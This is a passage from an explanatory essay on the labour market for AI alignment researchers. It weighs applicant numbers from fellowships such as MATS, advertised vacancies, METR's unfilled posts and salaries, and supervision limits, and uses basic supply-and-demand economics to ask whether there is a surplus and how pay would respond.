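# Are there too many AI alignment researchers for the money and jobs available, and what would that do to their pay?

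## The claim that there are too many alignment researchers

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which covers all work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including evaluation, security and policy. AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes employ alignment researchers, and philanthropic foundations fund much of the work outside the companies. Newcomers have complained since at least 2023 that the field has far more applicants than jobs, but some employers report that they have money and cannot find people to hire. The disagreement matters for pay because wages tend to fall when there are too many qualified people and rise when there are too few.

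The two complaints appeared together in February 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) observed that every new role on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in that movement, seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. Nick asked how a problem could count as neglected if its employers turned such people away, and why these organisations did not create more jobs when many of them had plenty of money. Nick also wondered whether slightly lower senior salaries might pay for a couple of extra researchers, citing a figure of $600,000 for one person at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit.

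Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that applicants often have great credentials but still don't fit the role, which tends to require particular skills and a good deal of background in AI safety or effective altruism. He added that a problem can need more people even when the organisations working on it have too few managers to absorb them. He also thought that Nick underrated how hard it is to coordinate a growing staff.

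Nick did not accept either point as it stood. Any employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who can deliver soonest with the least supervision over one who would be excellent after a couple of months' training. By contrast, technology companies expanded fast during the pandemic by hiring people who were not quite ready and training them, which Nick regarded as a sign of real urgency. And if the shortage is of managers, funders should spend on middle management and onboarding until it ends.

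The pandemic comparison is the weaker half of this argument, because large companies can absorb a bad hire. Another commenter, Ian Turner, made this point about Google, which had a little under 50,000 employees in 2013 and could take risks on any one of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, had about 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so one bad hire there would make up nearly 3 per cent of the staff. The argument about managers is harder to dismiss. Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several charities in the movement, came closest to answering it by saying that the movement has little expertise in growing organisations and is acquiring it slowly, which more or less concedes the premise. MATS Research, which runs a well-known training programme for alignment researchers, found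 the same problem in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It reported that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they mostly hired people who needed little supervision.

Nobody in the thread denied that many capable people apply and few get in. The commenters disagreed about how 80,000 Hours should describe the situation. NickLaing asked whether the field should create jobs before calling for more people. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the call to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after the first 50 customers.

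By the end of the year the call had become more urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She said that many AI safety organisations could not grow as fast as they needed to because they could not find the right people, and that substantial funding was available for good projects. But she also said that employers want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and that applicants should expect rejections.

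### Who sells this labour, who buys it and who pays

Economists treat workers as sellers of labour and employers as buyers. Alignment researchers sell different kinds of labour, and an employer who wants one kind often has no use for another.

Students and recent graduates, mostly in computer science and related subjects, are the largest group and need the most direction. Some of them, along with older entrants, go through a fellowship. This is a paid training programme, usually a few months long, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists such programmes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines. They pay a stipend or cover costs, and most don't require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Fellows have a temporary income but still have to look for a job afterwards.

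People are also trying to move into AI safety from other careers. Emily Marais (2026) describes one such attempt in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, began to worry in late 2025 about AI's effect on web design, saw a video about a scenario of rapid AI progress, and set out to change field. Others are far more senior. Larkin's catalogue includes a paid research residency of six weeks to six months at the AI company Anthropic for established technical leaders.

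Senior alignment researchers are the smallest group. They can choose a research question, judge whether a result means anything, and supervise others, so nearly every employer wants to hire them.

Frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) can pay salaries out of revenue and investment, but their safety work is only partly open to outsiders. MATS Research found that labs separate research on new safety methods from the job of building those methods into products, and that they fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

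Nonprofits such as METR and the research group Epoch AI depend mainly on donations. Universities hire professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and the numbers usually depend on grants and on how many students a professor will take on. Governments also run institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute listed eight openings in October 2026, but at least four of them only invited people to register their interest.

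Funders give the nonprofits money, but the nonprofits are the employers and decide whether to use it to create jobs. The largest funder here is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. MATS Research's *Financial Transparency* shows that Coefficient Giving supplied about $15.5 million of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS Research received in 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also supports some of the groups to which she was sending applicants.

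This concentration means that nonprofits that look like separate employers may expand or contract together when one funder changes its mind. It does not mean that anyone plans the number of jobs. In the earlier thread *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a hiring manager remarked that "the movement" is just a mix of people and organisations doing their own thing. A funder may want the field to double and still find that no grantee is ready to hire. METR is the clearest case. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had already said in an interview retold by Business Standard that its difficulty was finding talent rather than money.

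### What supply, demand and a surplus are

In economics, demand for alignment researchers means the number that employers are able and willing to pay for at a given wage. The world may need a thousand more while employers have demand for only fifty. This difference explains much of the February exchange, in which 80,000 Hours was talking about the world's need for researchers and the applicants were facing employers' limited demand.

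As an example from an ordinary trade, suppose a town has several bakeries and the going rate for a baker could be any of three hypothetical figures.

| Hourly pay | Bakers willing to work | Bakers the bakeries want | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | 90 | 105 | Shortage of 15 |
| $20 | 100 | 100 | Balance |
| $22 | 110 | 95 | Surplus of 15 |

The second column, plotted against pay, gives the supply curve. It rises because people differ in their reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person would take a given job. Ninety of these bakers would work for $18 or less, and another ten have a minimum between $18 and $20. The third column gives the demand curve, which falls as pay rises because each additional baker adds less to what the shop can sell and at some point costs more than he or she brings in. Nonprofits face a similar limit. Zarosa suggested to Nick that an organisation that hires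 too many people ends up spending more than it creates in impact.

A surplus exists when more qualified people want a job at the current wage than employers want to hire. A shortage is the reverse. The same town, with the same bakers, has a surplus at $22 and a shortage at $18, so "too many bakers" has no definite meaning unless a wage is specified.

The word "qualified" matters just as much. Suppose pay is $22 and the bakeries still want 95 people, but now insist on bakers who can run the night shift alone. Of the 110 who are willing, 60 can. The bakeries fill 60 posts and complain of 35 vacancies, while the other 50 trained bakers complain that there is no work, and both complaints are accurate. The bakeries could train the 50, but each learner would need to work alongside an experienced baker, and the bakeries are already short of experienced bakers.

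Conor Barnes and MATS Research describe roughly that position, and it shows why a simple headcount misleads. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists? (2023)* found 28 entry-level research and engineering jobs in AI safety in the United States and compared them with more than 65,000 computer science graduates a year. It concluded that there would be a "massive surplus of labor" even if under 1 per cent of those graduates wanted to enter the field. One per cent would be 650 people, or 23 for each job. But the comparison does not account for how many of the 650 could do the research, and it sets a whole year's graduates against one month's vacancies on one job board.

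Alignment is not necessarily unusual in having both rejected applicants and frustrated recruiters. Fortune (2026) reported a similar gap in the general job market, where four in five job seekers surveyed by LinkedIn felt unprepared to find a job that year.

The effect of a surplus on pay depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in the wage. The elasticity of labour demand is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when the wage rises by one per cent. In the table, the wage rises 10 per cent, from $20 to $22, and the bakeries want 5 per cent fewer bakers, so the elasticity of demand is 0.5. The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work rises when the wage rises by one per cent. In the table, 10 per cent more bakers are willing to work after the 10 per cent rise, so the elasticity of supply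 is 1.

If 15 more bakers moved to the town, all willing to work for $18, there would be 115 bakers for 100 jobs at the old wage of $20. If pay is free to move, it would fall to $18, where the bakeries want 105 bakers and 90 of the original bakers plus the 15 newcomers are willing to work. The 15 per cent influx would cut pay by 10 per cent. Newcomers lower pay less when employers respond more strongly to a drop in wages. With an elasticity of demand of 2, for example, pay would fall only to $19 and the bakeries would employ 110 bakers.

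Employers may also keep pay at $20, hire the best 100 of the 115 and leave the other 15 looking. The surplus then lasts, and it shows up in the number of people still looking for jobs rather than in lower pay.

### The figures that would settle the dispute

Whether there is a surplus of alignment researchers, and how that would affect their pay, depends on the answers to five questions. The questions need to be answered in order, because each answer relies on the ones before it.

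1. How many people could do the work? Applications are a poor guide, since one person may send out dozens. The count also has to state a standard, such as "could contribute under a mentor" or "could lead a project alone", because the two standards will give very different totals.

2. How many posts are there? Advertisements can overstate the number, as the AI Security Institute's list shows, and can understate it where labs hire internally. The number is also moving. In October 2026 the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, passed on a LinkedIn finding that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91 per cent in a year.

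3. How much money stands behind the posts, and would more of it create more of them? If employers already have funds that they cannot spend on staff, as METR did, a larger grant will not do much for the people in the queue.

4. What does the work pay, and what could the same people earn elsewhere? METR's advertisements offered up to $503,000, and Segye Ilbo found Anthropic advertising $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment research engineers and scientists. Those figures describe a few experienced people. A doctoral student or a fellow lives on a stipend, and the surplus, if there is one, may lie entirely at that end.

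5. How far would pay move if the number of people or posts changed? This is where the elasticities come in, and they may differ by seniority. If the researchers METR wants already work elsewhere and would move for a better offer, raising pay would fill its posts, partly at the expense of other safety employers. If hardly anyone yet has the skills, higher offers will mostly raise the pay of those who do, until training produces more of them.

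## Counting the people who could do the work

One training programme shows how much the number of capable people depends on the standard they have to meet. MATS Research runs MATS, a fellowship of about three months with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks the summer 2026 applicants through the selection process.

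| Standard | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other interest from at least one mentor group | 519 | 23.6% |
| Earned a place on at least one mentor group's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The last row mostly measures the number of places, since the cohort had room for about 120 fellows. The ranked lists are a better measure of how many people were suitable. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses them as its main outcome because the size of the cohort limits offers but not rankings. By that measure, there were 1.5 suitable people for every offer, compared with more than 17 applicants. The true figure may be somewhat above 1.5, because a mentor with two places has little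 reason to rank thirty people.

Higher standards reduce the number further. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS had mentors assess 56 fellows. The mentors thought that 77 per cent could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 per cent could found a research organisation. If the same shares held for the 126 people with offers in 2026, about 52 could get the company job and about 20 could found an organisation. The number of potential alignment researchers in that round of applications therefore ranges from 2,203 to about 20, depending on the standard used.

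### Hobbhahn's estimate of 2 to 20 people per place

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated that there were roughly 2 to 20 times as many capable people as available places. The low figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the high figure counts those who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring.

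Hobbhahn drew on cases where people he thought good enough were rejected by Apollo in its own hiring round, by MATS, by the training programmes MLAB and REMIX, and by employers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. He also knew MATS graduates who seemed employable but were struggling to find full-time work, and qualified people in other machine learning jobs who wanted to move into AI safety but could not. Recruiters had told him they turned good candidates away for lack of money or mentors.

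He wrote that he had no solid methodology and would love someone to do the estimate properly. He could not publish the numbers behind his impressions because some were confidential. He also called his piece biased. He had just founded an organisation, so he obviously believed there was a gap to fill, and a large pool of unused talent would support his argument that funders should back more new organisations.

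The overlap between his observations is a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. One person whom MATS, REMIX and Anthropic all rejected in the same year appears in three of the seven categories. The estimate also depends on what counts as a "place". Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. A factor of 20 implies 6,000 capable people if "places" means 300 existing posts, but only 1,000 if it means 50 vacancies.

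### More applicants and more fellowships since 2023

Interest has grown a lot, though not steadily. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, then 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Places grew more slowly, from 98 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort to the 120 announced on its *Summer 2026* page.

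Acceptance rates fell accordingly. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 4.3 per cent includes people who started an application but did not complete every stage; without them the rate was about 7 per cent. Among completed applications, the rate then fell to 5.7 per cent in summer 2026, so MATS became harder to enter, although comparing 5.7 per cent with 4.3 per cent would suggest the opposite.

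Other programmes have started or expanded. Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Larkin cites an estimate that it now accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applications, which would be at least 32 people. The Pivotal research fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship in April.

Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Żurek, who works on building up the field and had been in it for four months, read all the material on hiring she could find from the previous three years. She reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, a figure from her own research, which she had not yet published.

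She also found that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, which is odd if they are turning away good candidates. A commenter who has selected participants for ML4Good, a training programme, explained that the organisers might receive 100 applications, find that 15 meet a fixed standard and run the course for 15, though they would have taken 25 if 25 had been good enough. In that case a low acceptance rate reflects the standard and is little evidence of a shortage of places.

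The selectors may be wrong about who meets the standard. Żurek thinks that programmes lose many promising people because reviewers have very little time for each application. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) proposed checking this by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, to see who works full-time in AI safety 18 months later. She audited 17 programmes and found that none had published any follow-up of the applicants it rejected, so nobody knows how many of them could have done the work.

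These changes mainly affect the upper end of Hobbhahn's range. Many more people now want to enter the field, and many more have had some training, so the pool of those who could contribute with a mentor's help has almost certainly grown. The figures are much weaker evidence of how many people could contribute within a month. Not all the new fellows study alignment, either. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks at Anthropic: AI safety, security, the performance of machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations in autumn 2026.

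### Turning applications into people

yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, described one person's attempt to get into a fellowship. This applicant tried seven programmes and spent about 60 hours on the forms, tests and interviews. Three made offers: SPAR, which is online and unpaid; ERA, in Cambridge; and Astra, in Berkeley, which yeedrag chose. MATS and another programme, MARS, said no. LASR Labs offered a final interview, which yeedrag declined after getting into Astra, and the seventh application was still open.

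This person appears in the programmes' statistics as seven applicants, three successful candidates and two rejected ones. Hobbhahn's method would have the same problem, because an observer at MATS would think a capable person was being wasted even though that person had a place at Astra.

People also apply to the same programme more than once. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26 per cent, had applied to an earlier cohort. The last two cohorts on record together drew 3,506 applications. If all 569 had applied to the previous cohort, those applications came from about 2,900 different people.

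Suppose fellowships across the field have 2,000 places a year, the bottom of Żurek's range, and accept one application in ten. They would receive roughly 20,000 applications. An average acceptance rate of 3 per cent would imply about 67,000, which is hard to believe when MATS, one of the best-known programmes, got 2,210 for its largest cohort. Less selective programmes must therefore produce a large share of the graduates. SPAR, for example, accepted around 18 per cent of applicants in yeedrag's round.

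If each person sent four applications, which is a guess, there were 5,000 applicants. Two applications each would mean 10,000 people, and seven each, as in yeedrag's case, would mean about 2,900. With 5,000 people and 2,000 places, up to 40 per cent of applicants could get a place somewhere, even though the programmes reject 90 per cent of applications.

The last step is to choose a standard. The table below applies the MATS percentages to the 5,000.

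| Standard | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to at least one fellowship | all | 5,000 |
| Would reach review by MATS mentors | 36.5% of applicants | 1,825 |
| Would make a MATS mentor group's ranked list | 8.6% of applicants | 430 |
| Could get an offer from a company's safety team after training | 41% of those ranked | 176 |
| Could found a research organisation after training | 16% of those ranked | 69 |

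If there were 200 vacancies, another invented number, the 5,000 people would amount to 25 applicants for each one. A MATS mentor would consider about two of those 25, and a company's safety team would hire fewer than one. So there looks to be a huge surplus if we count every applicant, but a shortage if we count only those a safety team would hire.

The calculation illustrates a method and shouldn't be treated as an estimate. People who apply only to easier programmes are probably weaker on average than those who apply to MATS, so 430 may be too high. The bottom two rows rely on opinions that mentors gave more than two years ago about 56 of their own fellows. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone who skips fellowships and applies directly for jobs. Hobbhahn thought the field overlooked many engineers at technology companies who would join an AI safety organisation but would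 not risk a period of independent research. Professionals with at least 15 years' experience in other fields are now applying too, and one organisation received 670 applications for one special projects position.

### Why strong applications do not settle the matter

A simpler method is to count the people with impressive CVs, as Nick did when he pointed to applicants with elite credentials. This assumes that people with impressive CVs could do the work. MATS (2026) tested something close to that assumption, using applications and mentors' ratings from several cohorts.

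Applicants who scored higher on a standard coding test were more likely to get in. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the better score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those who became fellows, the scores barely correlated with how highly their mentors later rated them. MATS found the same pattern in three cohorts and recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. The details in the application explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

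These results come only from people who got in. If nearly all of them could code well, differences in their scores would not matter much, and the test might still be useful for ruling out people who can't code. So the data show that it is hard to tell from an application which of the stronger candidates will do the work well, but not that everyone in the pool could do it. yeedrag scored a perfect 600 on the test and did not get into MATS, but knew people who got in with 480, well below the average of 540.

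Thomas-Walters cites a similar case, in which a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating, on a ten-point scale, had barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out best had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". So 300 impressive applications don't prove there are 300 capable researchers, and a rejection is weak evidence that someone couldn't do the job.

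### People who already work in the field

A full count of supply includes both the people who already have jobs in the field and the capable people outside it. In the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, 68 active technical AI safety organisations had about 620 full-time equivalents, and 45 organisations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters had 489. The total was about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. Żurek looked for a reasonably reliable figure for 2026 but did not find one. The technical side had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 750 in 2026.

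The headcount has errors in both directions. It covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said the centre had about 18. A Cambridge institute is listed with 25 people, but one member thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions. The list also has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40. The true number of technical staff could easily be a few hundred higher, especially if company teams have grown beyond the 40 people listed for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

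Even so, fellowships may produce about twice as many graduates in 2026 as the whole field employed in 2025. That count includes some people more than once. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,500 completed fellowships would represent about 1,650 to 2,050 people. This adjustment overcorrects for the many people who do their two fellowships in different years, but it also misses some repeat fellows because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

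MATS now reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Żurek found an earlier figure of 80 per cent for alumni from before 2025. The drop doesn't prove that jobs have become scarcer, because the two groups differ and the newest graduates have had less time to find work. Clay also estimated about 80 per cent across the nine fellowships he studied, but he judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, and he could only see people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

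Alumni surveys are prone to survivorship bias because people who succeeded are easier to find and more willing to answer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those eligible. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the roughly 85 non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where. MATS acknowledges the same weakness in its 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, and advises reading the results as an upper bound.

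Other programmes disclose less. Thomas-Walters found that only 2 of the 17 she audited gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to AI safety or security work, but only in recruitment posts. The policy-focused Talos Fellowship gives raw numbers, 58 out of 83, but in an appeal for donations. Żurek points out that MATS alumni are not representative of other programmes' graduates, because MATS's prestige may help them find work. Applying MATS's 75 per cent to all of this year's graduates would add 1,500 to 1,900 people to the field, more than the field's total headcount in 2025.

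### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Most people in these totals work on some form of AI safety, but there is no agreement on how many of them study alignment. *PSA* (2026), a short online post from June, argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. It listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group; probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. It said most of the field does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy, or building controls to limit the damage from a misaligned system.

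One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred people". The writer counted people who study how to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, how models generalise from their training, and what happens inside them, as well as people who provoke bad behaviour in models to study it. Much of this research uses today's models, but the writer expected many of its lessons to remain important for stronger ones. Another commenter asked why the Alignment Research Center's ambitious attempt to understand how models work inside should count when similar work with current methods did not.

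The authors later added a note calling their original title unnecessarily provocative. They had written the post quickly, after meeting someone who assumed that much of the field worked directly on superintelligence. They said they weren't criticising other work and didn't work on alignment themselves. Their main point still holds after the correction, because even a few hundred people is well short of the 1,100 in the headcount.

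The disagreement is mostly about whether methods that work on present systems will still work on far stronger ones. Someone who doubts this will count only research meant to work at any level of capability. The closest categories in the 2025 headcount are "agent foundations" and "theoretical AI safety research", whose active organisations had 12 people in total. The count rises to hundreds for someone who expects progress to carry over from one generation of models to the next.

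For a question about pay, the best way to define the pool of researchers is by whom employers would hire. If a company would hire the same person to study the inside of a model or to build controls around it, both kinds of researcher compete for the same jobs and belong in one count, whatever they think of each other's chances of success with superintelligence. By that test, "a few hundred" is a better starting point than "almost nobody", and it may be too low, because people can move into alignment from neighbouring work when a post opens. Theorists may be an exception, because hundreds of good programmers who can run experiments on language models don't help a group that needs a mathematician to develop new theory.

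## Counting jobs and the supervisors they depend on

The number of jobs depends on the definition as much as the number of people does. Suppose a nonprofit with six researchers advertises one post, would create four more for outstanding candidates, and has enough senior staff to train two newcomers without harming its research. It has one job if we count advertised vacancies, five if we count the posts it wants to fill, and two if we count the newcomers it can absorb. Job boards record advertised vacancies, while employers who complain of a talent shortage usually mean the posts they want to fill. The chances of someone who needs training depend mostly on how many newcomers employers can absorb.

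### Advertised vacancies

The 80,000 Hours job board had more than 300 AI safety roles open at one time in September 2025, according to Conor Barnes's *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025). *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by 80,000 Hours, reports an average of 63 new adverts a month for AI-related roles in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, with the highest monthly total up to that point in January 2025.

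The number of jobs advertised over a year is easy to confuse with the number open at one time. At 105 adverts a month, the board carries 1,260 a year, and if each stays up for three months, a little over 300 are open on any given day. Żurek's 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026 come to about seven or eight for each of 300 open roles, but at most two for each of the 1,260 advertised over the year. The second ratio is fairer because graduates also arrive over a whole year.

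Even so, the ratio of two graduates per job understates the competition. The board includes jobs in policy, communications, operations and information security, and people who already work in the field also apply.

Some of the growth in adverts may not reflect growth in jobs. 80,000 Hours says its staff got better at finding jobs over the period, have to judge which roles belong on the board, and know nonprofits better than companies or governments. The yearly average rose by 67 per cent, but the number of new adverts levelled off in 2024 after rising through 2023.

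Most of the adverts were for people with either one to four or five to nine years' experience. Fewer were for complete beginners or for senior people, but employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire someone with decades of experience, and they may not advertise such posts. The board therefore probably reflects how few jobs there are for beginners but understates the demand for senior people.

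Adverts are a poorer guide to hiring at the frontier labs, which fill many of their safety engineering jobs internally. Over the year to early 2025, 80,000 Hours posted fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. That could mean OpenAI slowed its hiring and Google DeepMind sped up, or only that they changed what they advertised.

LinkedIn reported a 91 per cent rise in AI safety vacancies over 12 months, a figure its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, presented at a conference. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) gives examples of the jobs now classed as AI safety. They are a data scientist on a safety team at OpenAI, an analyst at Anthropic who enforces safety rules in areas such as child protection, a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google, and a manager at Meta who works on governance, risk and compliance. The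 OpenAI job might involve something close to alignment research, but the other three almost certainly don't.

Four examples aren't enough to work out alignment's exact share of the increase, but that share could be small even if alignment vacancies grew quickly. Suppose there were 1,000 AI safety vacancies a year ago and 100 of them were in alignment research. A 91 per cent rise brings the total to 1,910. If alignment vacancies doubled to 200, they would supply 100 of the 910 additional jobs, and the other 810 would be in work such as compliance and content policy. An alignment researcher therefore can't infer from the overall rise how much their own job market has grown.

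### METR's unfilled posts

An employer can advertise far fewer jobs than it would like to fill. In June, METR (2026) listed two openings, one for technical staff and one for an infrastructure engineer, along with a form for people interested in future jobs. But 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) retells in Chinese an August interview in which Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally grow to many times its size of about 35 people; tripling would take about 70 hires.

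Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that the shortage of researchers already limited how many questions it could study, especially about the internal reasoning of AI systems. He said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people. Beth Barnes's view that money is not the obstacle looks right. The roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced later in August would pay all 35 staff its top advertised salary of $503,116 for about four years, before any spending on computing or overheads.

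The two adverts help to explain why hundreds of newcomers don't solve METR's problem. METR was hiring mainly for the team that runs and improves its tests of AI models. It wanted experienced people who knew what tends to succeed and fail in frontier machine learning research, and who could lead large software projects from idea to delivery. The infrastructure engineer job required at least eight years' experience with cloud systems, while familiarity with AI safety was only an advantage. METR also wanted its technical staff in Berkeley, usually for three to five days a week. Someone fresh from a fellowship could be a poor match even with strong research ideas.

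METR has offered higher salaries over time. An earlier advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, and the post advertised in June has a range of $285,548 to $503,116. In September, Davi Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a blog post very critical of METR, quoted a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyber incidents. The jobs differ, so these figures don't measure a pay rise for the same work, but they are consistent with METR having trouble hiring at its old rates. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it pays about as much as the AI companies but, unlike them, cannot offer shares. He thought that more of the companies' staff might join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation.

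METR gave its donors a more cheerful account in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It credits "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support for its success in hiring excellent researchers, some from top doctoral programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. An organisation has reason to tell donors that it is spending their money well and to tell a journalist that the field needs more people. Both accounts can be accurate if METR is finding good people but far fewer than it would like.

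If METR did find 70 suitable people in one year, two-thirds of its staff would be new, and the original 35 would have to train them while still testing each new AI model. None of the reports of the interview gives a figure for how many people METR could hire without its work suffering. The Barnes interview is good evidence that METR wants to hire more experienced people, but it doesn't establish that there are 70 or more openings.

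### Why employers do not train the people they reject

The limit on taking on newcomers is supervision capacity, the number of junior researchers an organisation's senior staff can direct without the work getting worse. MATS Research found in 23 interviews at the end of 2025 that this limit holds even when there is money to hire, and that growing too quickly can overwhelm an organisation's senior staff.

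Organisations with no time to train people also have no time to recover from a bad hire, which is why, according to MATS Research, they rely so heavily on having worked with a candidate before or on a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they trust. They learn more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

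Fellowships matter partly because a mentor who has watched someone work for months can give an employer this kind of reference. But interviewees said three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

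A capable person whom nobody in the field knows is therefore at a serious disadvantage. Some of the experienced people employers want may already exist, perhaps in another industry, but have no one to vouch for them. To that extent, the shortage arises because employers know too little about candidates, and higher pay would attract more applications without helping employers choose between them.

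Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules limited how many posts they could advertise.

The interviews are weaker evidence on how common each problem is. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees raised each point. It also chose the organisations itself and held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. It has a stake in the findings, since it runs a training programme and asked for donations in the same post. But its finding that employers would rather hire somebody senior is more credible, because an organisation that trains newcomers has little to gain from reporting it.

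In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations and got a more encouraging answer. These employers found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Several respondents thought talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready for a job after a short course or a fellowship. Barnes concluded that applicants often don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill.

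The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the MATS interviews, because the respondents who thought a course or fellowship could be enough made an exception for technical research, the part of the field that MATS Research mostly asked about. The survey suggests that a newcomer with some policy or operations experience has a better chance than one who wants to do alignment research. It can't support much more than that, because the published summary has no tallies, doesn't name the respondents and doesn't give the number of people who declined to answer. The summary also appeared in a newsletter for job hunters, so it may stress the hopeful answers.

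### A model of supervision

In a simple model, the number of supervisors limits the number of junior jobs. Suppose there are S senior researchers and each can supervise k juniors, so the field has kS junior posts. Each year a share p of the juniors become senior, and a share d of the seniors leave for other work or for jobs where they supervise nobody. The numbers of seniors and junior posts then both grow at the rate g = kp − d. Junior vacancies come from this growth and from promotions, so kS(g + p) open each year.

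Suppose there are 100 seniors (S) and three junior posts for each senior (k), and that each year 10 per cent of juniors are promoted (p) and 10 per cent of seniors leave (d). In the first year, 30 of the 300 juniors become senior and 10 seniors leave, which brings the number of seniors to 120 and the number of junior posts to 360. The 270 juniors who were not promoted keep their posts, so 90 posts are open to newcomers.

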